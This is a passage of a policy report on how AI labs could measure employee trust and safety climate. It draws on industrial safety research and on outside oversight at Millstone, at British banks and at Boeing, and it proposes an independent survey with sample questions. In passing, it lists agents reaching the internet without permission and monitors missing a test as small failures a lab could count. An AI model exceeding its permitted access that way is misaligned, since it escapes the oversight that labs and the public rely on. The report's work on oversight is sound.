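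In the same meta-analysis, the part of safety climate that most reliably predicted injuries was whether workers thought management was committed to safety. This is also the part closest to trust in leaders' decisions.

Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018), in *Safety climate and safety outcomes*, pooled 120 samples with 81,213 people to test whether a questionnaire written for one industry works better than a general one. Industry-specific questionnaires were better at predicting how safely workers behaved and how risky they thought their work was. General ones were better at predicting other adverse events, but no better at predicting accidents and injuries. A lab could therefore reasonably start with general questions about management instead of waiting for a validated questionnaire about AI.

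### How accidents lower survey scores

Workers may rate management lower after seeing a colleague get hurt, because the injury is evidence of how safe their workplace is. Beus and colleagues argued that many researchers had overlooked this when they compared survey answers with earlier injuries and treated any link as evidence that a poor safety climate leads to injuries. The correlation was slightly stronger when the injuries came before the survey, but the margins of error overlap too much to show that injuries affect climate more than climate affects injuries.

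Suppose an explosion at a factory in March lowers its staff's trust, and the factory surveys them in June. A researcher who compares the survey with all of that year's accidents will find low trust and an explosion at the same factory, even if trust was high in February.

Surveying people first removes only part of the problem. If a plant has old pipes that leak every year, last year's leaks will lower this year's score, and the pipes will then leak again. The survey will appear to have predicted the new leaks, but anyone who had read last year's maintenance log could have predicted them too. To find out whether a survey adds anything to what past accidents already show, researchers would have to compare workplaces with similar accident records but different scores. The simple correlations in the table don't make that comparison.

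A few research teams have followed the same workplaces over time, with mixed results. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarizes three of these studies. Zohar, whose questionnaire started this field, found in 2000 that safety climate predicted minor injuries at a manufacturer over five months. Mearns and colleagues studied 13 offshore oil and gas installations and found links in the expected direction, but these were not statistically significant and weakened in the second year. Neal and Griffin followed groups of hospital staff for five years. They found that climate alone did not predict accidents the following year, but it predicted how motivated people were to work safely, which influenced how safely they behaved, and that behavior did predict accidents.

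Surveys also seem to become less predictive over time. Among the studies Beus and colleagues pooled that surveyed workers before the injuries occurred, the link between survey results and injuries was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. The length of that period explained 39% of the variation between those studies.

Underreporting distorts the results in the other direction. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* cites research by Probst and colleagues that linked a poorer safety climate with more underreporting. If a trusting site has 20 injuries and records them all, while a fearful site has 45 and records a third of them, the fearful site will have only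 15 recorded injuries and look safer. The real link between distrust and injuries may therefore be stronger than the recorded one.

### Leaks, fires and reactor shutdowns

Researchers mostly study everyday injuries because there are enough of them to count. The main worry at AI labs is closer to process safety, where the failures that matter most are rare. If a disaster struck 1% of plants each year, researchers following 63 plants would see about six in a decade, which is too few to learn much from. They have to count smaller failures and assume that these are related to the large ones.

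*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) studied a multinational manufacturer that handles hazardous chemicals. In 2007 the company invited about 16,000 employees to take a survey, and 51% replied. The study used 7,728 of the replies, from 62 sites, and counted each site's environmental releases, fires and cases of property damage in the year before the survey and the year after.

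Only two of the survey's 12 statements had a statistically significant link with later incidents, a link that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. One was "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site", and the other was that managers promptly correct safety problems. The housekeeping statement had a correlation of −0.44 with small fires in the following year and −0.42 with the more serious of the two classes of release that the researchers could analyze.

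These results need some caution because Payne and colleagues compared 12 survey statements with 12 kinds of later incident and found five significant correlations. If the survey predicted nothing, about seven of the 144 correlations would still look significant by chance. But the two strongest would each arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries, so they probably reflect real relationships.

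The researchers took one of the other statements from the questionnaire that the Baker panel used at BP's refineries. It concerned whether operators could take corrective action, including shutting down equipment, when safety devices failed. The answers had almost no connection with later incidents, even though the statement seems well suited to a safety survey. Payne and colleagues suggest that nearly all the sites may have been good at this, which would leave little difference for the survey to detect. That explanation doesn't fit their own figures well, because answers to this statement varied more between sites than answers to the two that predicted incidents. Another possibility is that few workers have ever tried to shut a site down, so they know less about this than about whether the site is tidy, which they can see.

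Even here, the most severe incidents were too few to analyze. The company's category for them included property damage above $150,000.

The nuclear study by Morrow and colleagues covers a wider range of failures. Two of the three researchers worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. In the summer of 2010 they surveyed a random sample of about 100 people at each of 63 sites, 97% of the nuclear power plants operating in the United States. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. They then compared each plant's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011.

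| Measure of plant performance | Correlation, 2010 | Correlation, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that suggest a wider weakness | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Findings about human performance | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Recurring weaknesses that concern the regulator | −0.23 | −0.26 |
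| Extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Human error rate | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Worker injury rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Correlations of 0.26 or stronger were statistically significant. The 2011 column is the better test of prediction because some of the 2010 events happened before the survey. Seven of the 11 measures were significant in 2011, whereas chance alone would produce about one at most. The measures overlap, but this is much stronger evidence than the results from the chemical company.

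Only the worker injury rate had no significant correlation with the overall survey score in either year. In 2010 the correlation was practically zero. This fits the experience of BP and Transocean, which had good injury records despite serious process hazards. But the 2011 correlation only just missed significance, and two parts of the survey, on decision-making and on employees' questioning attitude, correlated with that year's injuries. The safest reading is that the survey was at least as informative about the condition of the plant as about injuries to its workers, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use surveys at AI labs.

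Some of the other measures are not fully independent of what the survey measures. Employees who distrust their managers are more likely to complain to the regulator, so the link between low scores and complaints may only show that the survey detected distrust. Inspectors who know that a plant has a troubled workforce may also look harder for faults. Neither explanation accounts well for the links between low scores and reactor shutdowns, chemical impurities or lost output.

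None of the 11 measures counts nuclear accidents. An unplanned shutdown can mean that a safety system worked. Morrow and colleagues call their findings exploratory and don't know whether the results apply to other industries.

Hospitals also resemble AI labs in that their failures mainly harm people who don't work there. *Enhancing hospital safety* cites research by Singer and colleagues that linked a better safety climate, particularly among frontline staff, with fewer patient safety events. If the same is true at a lab, the answers of people who run tests and watch for alerts deserve separate attention. But *Enhancing hospital safety* also warns that researchers have not yet established that a better safety climate improves safety.

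### What a bad result means when failures are rare

To judge how worried to be about a particular team, a board needs the survey's predictive value (the probability that a failure follows a bad result), not just a correlation.

Suppose a company has 1,000 units, such as teams, plants or hospital wards, and 10% of them have a serious failure in a given year. The company flags units with low trust, which includes 60% of the units that will fail and 20% of those that won't.

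| | Serious failure | No serious failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for low trust | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 240 units flagged for low trust, 60 have a failure during the year, so the predictive value is 25%. Of the other 760, 40 have one, or about 5%. The flagged units are therefore nearly five times as likely to have a failure, but three-quarters of them do not.

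The example slightly overstates how well surveys predict accidents, because its correlation between flags and failures is 0.28, compared with the 0.24 that Beus and colleagues found for everyday injuries.

The predictive value also depends heavily on how common failures are. If b is the share of units that fail, s the share of failing units that the survey flags, and f the share of other units that it flags, then

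predictive value = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

With s at 60% and f at 20%, the results are:

| Units that fail in a year | Chance that a flagged unit fails | Chance that an unflagged unit fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 25% | 5% |
| 30% | 56% | 18% |

The same bad survey score implies a much higher chance of failure at a company where failures are common than at one where they are rare. Without knowing the underlying failure rate, no one can turn the score into a probability.

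A 25% chance of failure easily justifies an inspection. If the company inspected 240 units at random, it would reach about 24 of the 100 that were going to fail. By inspecting the 240 flagged units, it reaches 60. Suppose the inspectors find a serious fault in 80% of the flagged units that are going to fail and in 10% of the others. They will then find faults in 66 units and know what to repair in each. Without repair, 48 of the 66 (73%) would fail, compared with 25% of all flagged units.

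The survey result alone doesn't justify a verdict on a unit or its managers. If the company dismissed the manager of every flagged unit, 180 of the 240 dismissed managers would have run units that didn't fail. The company also shouldn't treat a unit as safe because its staff are content, since 40 of the 100 failures happen in units where trust is acceptable. When a failure could do enormous harm, a company might sensibly pause work over a 25% chance of one, but the pause wouldn't show that the team had done anything wrong.

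### What carries over to AI labs

Safety climate probably affects accidents at AI labs the same way it does in factories, by shaping how people behave. In the meta-analyses, climate correlates much more strongly with workers' own accounts of safe behavior than with accidents. Labs also depend on employees' behavior, such as whether someone stops a test after an alert or tells another team about a strange result. But without published surveys from the labs, outsiders can't check how strong the link is there.

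Comparing the labs would not show whether safety surveys predict accidents, because there are too few labs. With five companies, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Researchers would need about 130 separate workplaces to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24. A large lab has enough teams for that, but its failures are hard to attribute to a single team. Several groups at OpenAI had seen warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, so it isn't obvious which group's trust score researchers should link to the breach.

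Labs also change quickly. Beus and colleagues suggest that new technology, new procedures and changes in management could all weaken a survey's predictions over time. A lab may go through all three in a few months, so a yearly survey could describe conditions that no longer exist. Tracking incidents for only three months after a survey would reduce this problem but leave fewer incidents to count.

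Even counting incidents would be difficult, because the labs have not agreed on what counts as one. Nuclear plants all report unplanned shutdowns under the same definition, adjusted for reactor operating hours. OpenAI has disclosed incidents under its own framework, and another lab could use a higher threshold or disclose nothing. Underreporting would also distort the count. Payne and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by studying many sites of one company, all of which used the same definitions. A lab could similarly compare its own teams by counting small failures, such as agents reaching the internet without permission or monitors missing a test.

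The hardest problem is that an AI lab's employees may distrust AI development as a whole, and so give low scores on a safety survey even if their own team is careful and its managers listen. Beus and colleagues studied a related problem in ordinary workplaces, where some safety climate questionnaires also asked about other things, such as how inherently dangerous the job is. Questionnaires with more of these questions were more strongly linked to past injuries, but were no better at predicting later ones. Answers to questions about the dangers of AI in general might likewise reflect the latest incident without helping to predict the next.

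In the worked example, if general fear of AI led the survey to flag half of the units that weren't going to fail, instead of 20%, a flagged unit's chance of failure would drop from 25% to about 12%, barely above the 10% average for all units. Models may also fail in ways that no employee foresaw, even on careful and trusting teams. If the survey caught only 40% of failures for that reason, with false alarms still at 20%, a flagged unit's chance of failure would be 18% and an unflagged unit's about 8%. A lab can't do much about failures that nobody foresees, but it can reduce false alarms by asking about trust in its leaders' decisions separately from fear of the technology.

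## Independent measurement of employee trust in nuclear power, banking and aviation

Employees may hide their distrust from an employer that surveys them, and outsiders have to take the employer's word for the results. In nuclear power, banking and aviation, people other than management have questioned employees. A US regulator made the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut hire an outside overseer before it could restart its reactors. British banks paid for a shared survey that let each bank compare itself with its competitors. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of safety culture at Boeing. The overseer at Millstone had the most influence because the station couldn't earn money while it was shut. The bank survey gave the best comparisons, but it was voluntary, and it ended after several large banks stopped taking part.

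### Millstone's outside overseer

By the end of March 1996, Northeast Utilities had shut down all three reactors at Millstone. Workers had been moving used fuel out of the oldest reactor before it had cooled for as long as the license required, and the company had found faulty safety equipment at the other two. Lochbaum (2017), in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, writes that investigations by the company, a contractor and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that safety problems had built up because workers feared retaliation for reporting them.

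The company had known about this for years. Its own studies since 1991 had found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns, but it never carried out the recommendations in a coordinated way. Another internal study would have achieved little. In October 1996, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996) imposed much stricter terms:

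- Before restarting any reactor, the company had to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and hire an outside organization to oversee it. The NRC had to approve the organization, whose members could not have worked on the activities they would oversee.
- The overseer's staff could go anywhere on the site. They would survey employees, check how the company dealt with concerns and investigate alleged retaliation.
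- The overseer had to report to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least every quarter, so managers could not soften the findings first.
- The company had to respond to every recommendation.
- The oversight would continue until the NRC was satisfied that the company had fixed the original problems.

Northeast Utilities chose and paid Little Harbor Consultants. The NRC interviewed each member of the team by telephone and made both firms certify under oath that the consultants were financially independent. The contract also barred Little Harbor from working for Northeast Utilities for 12 months after the order ended. This ban was meant to stop the consultants from writing flattering reports in the hope of future work, according to *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (Travers, 1999).

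### How the results affected the restart

Little Harbor interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998, choosing people from every work group and department. It asked them whether they would raise a concern and whether they expected the company to handle it properly. The consultants also read case files, sat in on meetings and investigated incidents. They then rated the station on 12 attributes of a strong safety culture, using a scale that ran from red through three grades of yellow to green. A rating of red or the lowest yellow meant the station was not ready to restart.

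The first interviews produced a misleading figure. In August 1997 Little Harbor told the NRC's commissioners that 100% of the workers interviewed were willing to raise safety concerns. Lochbaum objected that the figure implied they all felt free to go to the company. In reply, Travers (1997), who ran the NRC's Millstone office, confirmed that it included people who might take a concern to the NRC instead. A worker who completely distrusted management could therefore have counted as willing to speak up.

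Answers to a different question that year were less positive. Lochbaum reports that 11% of the workforce knew of colleagues who would not use the company's special program for raising concerns. This doesn't mean that 11% of workers were silent, since several people could have had the same colleague in mind. But workers may find it easier to report a colleague's fear than to admit their own.

The company also made new mistakes while the consultants were monitoring it. In the summer of 1997 it disciplined two contractors who worked on valves, then decided the discipline was inappropriate and reversed it. Little Harbor investigated this case and another in the training department. In response, the company created a board of senior managers to review proposed reprimands, suspensions and dismissals. The board had to consider whether each action might be retaliation, and whether it might frighten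 other employees even if it was justified.

*Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) reports complaint counts as well as survey evidence. The NRC received 74 allegations about Millstone in 1997, the most for any nuclear plant and up from 71 in 1996. Over the same period, concerns reported to the company rose from 96 to 199. NRC staff did not take the high totals as a sign of failure, because managers had been urging people to come forward. The ratio of company reports to NRC allegations is more informative than either total. It rose from about 1.4 in 1996 to 2.7 in 1997, which suggests that workers were becoming more willing to raise concerns with the company first.

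In April 1998 Little Harbor rated the company's performance acceptable for restart. NRC staff agreed, relying considerably on the consultants' findings as well as their own inspections. The commissioners authorized the restart of Unit 3 that June.

By then Little Harbor had made about 111 recommendations, and the company had responded to all but four. The consultants had accepted 67 of the responses, although they wanted to keep monitoring 24 of these, and were still evaluating another 40. So the order got the company to respond, but the NRC let the reactor restart before the consultants had approved every response.

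### Weaknesses of the Millstone arrangement

Workers had a reason to give favorable answers in the second round of interviews. Unit 3 had been shut for almost two years by then, and its restart depended partly on what they told the consultants. An employee worried about losing their job might well have played down a problem. Little Harbor's own investigations gave it some protection against this, because workers' anxiety would not make the case files more favorable.

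The rule against future work also didn't last. Northeast Utilities wanted to keep Little Harbor for periodic assessments after the order ended, which meant changing the contract. NRC staff did not object because they thought Little Harbor had been suitably critical, and some local residents wanted it to stay. That was reasonable in this case, but the next overseer to sign such a contract might expect the client to waive the rule if the relationship went well.

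Some critics thought the regulator was too lenient. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight of Millstone Station's Employee Concerns* (1999), Chairman Shirley Jackson acknowledged accusations that the agency was trying to "whitewash" the harassment of employees. The NRC's inspector general had just sent her a report on how the agency's staff had handled harassment complaints. The commissioners nevertheless lifted the order, on the condition that Little Harbor's audits continue.

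Lochbaum often criticized the NRC but judged that its interventions at Millstone and several other plants had lasting success. He attributed later safety problems at these plants to poor maintenance, bad procedures and broken equipment rather than to safety culture. That distinction is not entirely clear-cut, because poor maintenance can result from poor safety culture, as it did at Texas City.

The NRC also missed a serious case soon afterwards. It considered the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio one of the safest in the country and moved inspectors' time to other plants. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking coolant had eaten through nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving about a quarter of an inch. Employees had raised concerns, but managers hadn't fixed the problems. Interviews that asked only whether people felt free to speak would probably have suggested that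 the plant's safety culture was healthy. The NRC later allowed the plant to restart on condition that an outside firm assess its safety culture every year for at least five years.

### The British banks' shared survey

The Banking Standards Board began as the industry's response to the 2008 financial crisis. According to the Financial Services Culture Board's *The FSCB has now closed*, the chairs of Britain's seven largest banks and building societies (lenders owned by their customers) commissioned the review that led to the board's creation. The board opened in April 2015 and changed its name to the Financial Services Culture Board in 2021. Membership was voluntary, and members' fees paid for its work.

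The Financial Services Culture Board surveyed employees of its member firms once a year from 2016 to 2022. According to the user guide it deposited with the survey data, respondents answered 36 core questions, mostly in random order, on a five-point scale. The survey mixed favorable and unfavorable statements about the firm to offset people's tendency to agree with any statement. Most firms invited all their staff, but a few of the larger ones invited a random sample. The board collected no names or email addresses and promised not to show individual answers to employers.

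| Year | Response rate | Responses (rounded) | Employees invited (rounded) | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 34% | 28,000 | 82,000 | 22 |
| 2017 | 34% | 36,000 | 106,000 | 25 |
| 2018 | 38% | 72,000 | 188,000 | 26 |
| 2019 | 42% | 82,000 | 195,000 | 29 |
| 2020 | 40% | 73,000 | 182,000 | 31 |
| 2021 | 35% | 46,000 | 130,000 | 24 |
| 2022 | 34% | 42,000 | 122,000 | 23 |

The board converted the answers into scores from 0 to 100 and generally weighted each department by its number of employees, so that a department with many replies didn't count for too much. Each firm could compare its score with those of its peers, both overall and for similar departments. A bank could see, for example, whether its risk and compliance staff were more worried than risk and compliance staff elsewhere. That is more useful than comparing them with the bank's own sales staff, whose different job might make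 them less worried at any bank.

In 2017, according to the Banking Standards Board, 761 employees from 11 of the 25 firms also joined focus groups, and the board interviewed 71 senior executives and non-executive directors from some of the firms.

*UK* (2018), a post on a corporate law blog, reported that 27% of bank employees surveyed in 2017 would worry about negative consequences if they raised concerns about how their organization operated. In 2018 the board asked employees who had wanted to raise a concern in the past year whether they had done so, and 63% had, according to Out-Law (2019). A lab would need a figure like this to interpret the number of safety complaints it receives. Employees were more willing to challenge organizational problems than to report bullying or harassment, according to City A.M.'s *Here’s how the banks are working to become worthy of your trust*.

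Scores rose in 2017, barely moved for two years and rose again in 2020. The Banking Standards Board found that the largest gains from 2016 to 2020 were on leadership and on how firms responded to employees' feedback.

Despite the huge samples, these percentages are less certain than they look. Only 34% of the people invited in 2017 replied, so the true share who feared the consequences of raising a concern could be anywhere from about 9% to 75%, depending on how the rest would have answered. The board usually included larger firms in comparisons only if their margin of error was about 7 percentage points or less, but that margin reflects only chance differences in who was sampled, not the views of people who ignored the survey.

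Voluntary surveys can get much higher response rates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that 87% of its staff responded to a voluntary, anonymous survey that its inspector general ran in 2009. Because only 13% did not respond, the lowest and highest possible shares of all staff who would give a particular answer are 13 percentage points apart.

### Why the shared survey ended

The Banking Standards Board published results for the industry but not for individual firms. It gave each firm's directors a private report and let them decide what to do. This probably made banks more willing to join, because a bad score wouldn't embarrass them in public. It also meant that a bank's customers, regulators and employees couldn't use the survey to hold that bank to account.

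Banks could also leave the survey. Barclays and Citi took part in 2019 but not afterwards, and NatWest and Santander were not listed after 2020. The number of employees invited fell by 37% between 2019 and 2022. The board required at least seven firms for a comparison, reduced to five from 2020, so that nobody could work out a single firm's results. Five firms qualified for the comparison of investment banking staff in 2020, but too few did in 2021 or 2022.

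An industry's average can also be misleading when firms leave the survey. If five equally large firms score 80, 75, 70, 65 and 60, their average is 70. If the lowest-scoring firm leaves, the average rises to 72.5 even though no employee has become more trusting. No public evidence shows that banks left the British survey because of bad scores, but outsiders can't rule it out because the board kept those scores private.

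At the start of 2023, the Financial Services Culture Board (2023) was solvent but not confident that its income would last the year, so it decided to close. The loss of large members probably contributed. The Lending Standards Board, another voluntary British body, later announced that it would close. Its chair said the withdrawal of the large high street banks had undermined its viability, according to Credit Connect's *Lending Standards Board announces closure*.

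The survey failed even though, as the Banking Standards Board reported, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called it "a terrific tool". No regulator required banks to take part, and a bank that left lost little more than the comparison with other banks.

### Boeing's expert panel

In 2020 Congress ordered an outside review of safety culture at manufacturers whose employees approve airliner designs on behalf of the FAA. In practice this meant Boeing. The FAA chose the panel, which first met in March 2023 and reported in February 2024, more than five years after the first 737 MAX crash.

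The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* draws on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each lasting at least an hour. However, the panel had to send its requests through two contacts at Boeing, and the company arranged the logistics of the interviews. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The report doesn't say what the lawyers told them, but an employee who already feared retaliation may have found the briefing intimidating.

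Panel members also signed a confidentiality agreement with Boeing, which kept proprietary information out of the report. The report gives no percentages from any of the surveys, so readers can't tell how closely Boeing's results matched the unions' results or the interviews. The panel said it found no objective evidence, in either the survey responses or the interviews, of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's description. It concluded from the interviews and union surveys that many employees did not know about the company's safety culture program.

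The interviews revealed the most about Speak Up, the confidential reporting system that Boeing launched in 2019. Boeing's policy described it as a preferred way to report concerns, but employees doubted that their reports would stay anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Managers did not consistently enter these reports into the company's safety system. A director who looked only at the number of Speak Up reports would therefore have missed many concerns. In some cases, a manager who decided employees' pay and promotion could also end up investigating a complaint from their own team.

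Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against the employees who approve designs for the FAA, the group it had surveyed about undue pressure in 2016. It had moved them away from the managers whose designs they judged. But the panel found that retaliation was still possible through salaries and the rankings used to decide who goes on furlough. Some of these employees also said their managers had treated them differently, or changed their assignments, after they raised concerns about interference. When the panel asked for data showing whether Boeing's measures to protect their independence worked, the company provided none.

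The panel made 53 recommendations. It advised Boeing to give the FAA an action plan within six months, tell employees what had happened to their reports, create a more independent way to investigate those reports, and hire outside organizations to assess its safety culture. In September 2024, the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 and said that Boeing was addressing them while the agency tracked each one. It did not report how many Boeing had completed. It also gave no new figures on whether employees trusted Speak Up, which would be a better measure of success than the number of recommendations completed.

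Boeing's experience also shows the risk of relying on voluntary promises. In 2009 the FAA was considering requiring manufacturers to have safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and controlling hazards. Boeing replied that companies would ideally adopt the ideas voluntarily, and that it expected little benefit to its own safety. The FAA accepted Boeing's voluntary system in 2020. Four years later, the panel found that many employees didn't understand it. According to a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing needed a system "with teeth", and the FAA was about to finalize a binding rule.

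### Independence, comparability and the power to get a response

| | Millstone | British banks | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who required it | The NRC | Nobody | Congress |
| Who chose the assessor | The owner, with the NRC's approval | Firms that chose to join | The FAA |
| Main evidence | Two rounds of interviews, case files and investigations | Up to about 82,000 survey responses a year | More than 250 interviews and seven existing surveys |
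| Comparison with similar firms | None | Every year | None |
| What the public saw | Findings about the station | Results for the whole industry | Findings about Boeing, without survey figures |
| Duty to respond | An answer to every recommendation | None | An action plan, which the FAA tracks |

Boeing had the least say over who assessed it but considerable control over how the assessors worked. Millstone's owner chose and paid its consultants but had less control over their work. Their president told the NRC that the company had never refused them information, meetings or interviews. Independence evidently depends on more than who pays. An assessor paid by the company can do a thorough job if a regulator approves the appointment, receives the reports directly and can keep the plant shut, while an official panel can struggle if it has to ask the company for every document.

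Only the bank survey could show whether a company was unusual. If 27% of Boeing's employees feared the consequences of raising a concern, its directors could not tell from that figure alone whether Boeing was worse than its competitors. But comparisons can also make directors complacent, because a bank could score above average in an industry where a quarter of employees were afraid to speak. At an AI lab, that level of fear could be dangerous even if every competitor's were higher.

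Interviews and surveys also have different strengths. Boeing's interviews showed why employees avoided Speak Up, while the bank survey could track answers to the same question for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Inspection Manual* now tells inspectors to combine interviews with observation, documents and case studies when they assess a plant's safety culture. That makes it harder for managers to coach staff on their answers, which have to match what inspectors see and read.

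### What a lab could copy without a new law

A lab could adopt most of the Millstone terms by contract. It could hire an outside assessor, let the assessor speak to anyone, and bar the assessor from other work for the lab for a year afterwards. The assessor could report to the executives and the board's safety committee at the same time, and the executives could promise to answer every recommendation in writing. These terms would give the assessor much more access than METR had when it examined the Hugging Face breach. A lab could also copy Millstone's review board for dismissals. The review board would make managers explain their reasons to someone else before the employee left, though it could not prove that a dismissal was fair. Including someone from outside the company would make it more credible than Millstone's board, whose voting members were all managers.

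Several labs could agree to ask their employees the same questions, as the banks did. If all six companies in AIWI's survey took part, they could meet the banks' minimum of five, but two refusals would make the comparison impossible under that rule. Agreeing to publish their own scores would remove the need for a minimum. The labs could also pay for several years in advance, so that the survey would not end as soon as one of them left.

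However, a contract can't force a lab to join, and the lab with the most distrustful staff has the strongest reason to refuse. It also can't stop executives from ending the arrangement after a bad result. Only a law or a regulator could require every lab to take part, reject an assessor who was too close to the company, and penalize a lab that ignored the findings. No U.S. agency appears to have the kind of power over AI labs that the NRC has over reactors.

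Government involvement wouldn't guarantee that anyone acted on the results. Lochbaum reports that in a 2012 survey, 39% of the NRC's staff did not believe they could tell their supervisor the truth without fear of reprisal, and he accuses the agency's managers of dismissing the problem. A regulator that assesses trust at AI labs should also publish a survey of its own staff.

The time these reviews take would be another problem. Little Harbor needed about a year to conclude that Millstone was ready, and the Boeing panel took almost as long to report after its first meeting. An AI lab could train and release several models in that time. A regulator would have to rely on short, frequent surveys in normal periods and reserve a full review like Millstone's for a lab that had already had a serious failure.

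Millstone's reactors were shut for physical and procedural faults, and the NRC then used evidence about employee trust to help decide when one of them could reopen. This is a better use of such evidence than banning a model because a team's survey score is low, since most teams with low scores will not have a serious failure. In July 2026, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding an intruder in its software store. Under a rule like Millstone's, it would first have had to convince an outside overseer that employees who knew about a problem could report it and that someone would act on their reports.

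## How a lab could run a survey that outsiders would believe

If a lab's executives write the survey questions, see the answers first and decide whether to publish them, a good score proves little, because outsiders might never have heard about a bad one. For outsiders to believe the survey, someone other than the executives has to control these steps. A lab could arrange this by contract, borrowing ideas from the overseer at Millstone and the British banks' shared survey.

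### The procedure, step by step

1. The board's safety committee hires an outside body to run the survey and hold the data, and nobody at the lab sees an individual answer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already contains suitable rules for choosing such a body. Anthropic wants the outsiders who review its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company and no relatives or partners there. It also wants to avoid reviewers whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.
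2. The outside body invites everyone who works for the lab on a fixed date, including contractors, and publishes how many people it invited and how many replied. A lab can usually drop contractors more easily than employees, so they may be more afraid to speak up, and the body should report their answers separately.
3. Before anyone answers, the body publishes the core questions, the groups it will report on and the dates of the survey. It then asks the same questions every three months. The Health Foundation, a British charity, warns that a safety culture survey used once and in isolation is "just a snapshot".
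4. The body sends the results to the board and the public at the same hour, on a date set in the contract. Executives then can't soften the report or hold it back until after a launch.
5. Within 30 days, management publishes a written answer to each finding. It states what the lab will change, who is responsible and by when, or explains why it disagrees. The next report lists any promises that management hasn't kept.

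The contract should also let the outside body announce that the lab has ended the survey or withheld something. Otherwise the lab could respond to a bad result by quietly ending the survey.

The body running the survey has to ensure that only employees can answer, without recording who gave which answer. It could email everyone a single-use link, but nervous employees might suspect that the link identifies them. It could instead let people draw an unmarked code from a box, with one box for each large department, and answer on their own phones. The body would then know how many people in a department had replied but not which ones. It would have to send reminders to everybody, but that is a minor inconvenience given that employees could check for themselves that the survey is anonymous.

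A low response rate would leave the true level of trust almost unknown, so the lab should give employees paid time to answer. Publishing the results every year doesn't guarantee a high rate. England's National Health Service (NHS) publishes an annual staff survey that asks about reporting safety concerns, but only 707,460 of its 1.4 million employees replied in 2023, according to *We are not getting safer* (2024). A lab with a few thousand employees should be able to get a higher response rate.

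### Ten sample questions

Employees would rate each statement below on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or choose "I don't know enough to say". They would answer questions 7 and 8 with yes or no.

| | Question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | When safety conflicts with a release date, the people who make the final decision usually choose well. | Trust in leaders' decisions |
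| 2 | Releasing [model] on [date] was the right decision, given what the company knew then. | Trust in leaders' decisions, recent case |
| 3 | Before restarting [test or training run] on [date], the company had dealt with the problems that interrupted it. | Trust in leaders' decisions, recent case |
| 4 | The public version of our latest risk report gives a fair picture of the internal version. | Trust in leaders' decisions |
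| 5 | I could report a safety concern here without harming my career. | Trust in speaking up |
| 6 | If I reported a safety concern, someone with the power to act would address it. | Trust in speaking up |
| 7 | In the past three months, have you had a safety concern about our work? If so, did you report it? | Trust in speaking up |
| 8 | Do you know of a serious safety problem that nobody is fixing? | Trust in speaking up |
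| 9 | A well-run company could keep the models we expect to build in the next year under control. | Belief that the technology can be made safe |
| 10 | Companies should be free to make these decisions without approval from anyone outside. | Whether labs should decide alone |

The first question doesn't mention the CEO because other executives may make the decisions that matter, as they reportedly do for everyday security at OpenAI. Question 9 separates fear of the technology from distrust of the people in charge. The last question covers Jacob Coxon's objection that private companies shouldn't decide alone.

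The outside body should choose the decisions for questions 2 and 3 by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the biggest release and the latest restart since the previous survey. If OpenAI's executives had made the choice in October 2026, they might well have asked about the canceled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which made the company look careful, rather than the July 7 restart of its hacking tests.

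Offering "I don't know enough to say" as an answer keeps people from guessing about decisions they never saw, but it also makes the results easy to present misleadingly. Suppose 1,000 people answer question 2: 240 agree, 160 disagree and 600 don't know. The lab could truthfully announce that 60% of those with a view supported the release, although only 24% of all respondents did. The body should publish the number of people who gave each answer. If many of the people who tested the model choose "I don't know", the lab probably isn't telling them how it used their results.

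Question 4 would suit Anthropic especially well, because the company promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Unlike outsiders, those employees can compare the unredacted reports with the redacted ones. The survey could ask this question only of people who have read both.

Question 6 resembles one that the NHS asks. According to the health management magazine HSJ, 49.8% of respondents in one NHS survey were confident that their organization would address their concerns. A lab could use the NHS wording to get a rough comparison, though managers may find it easier or harder to fix problems with an AI model than problems on a hospital ward.

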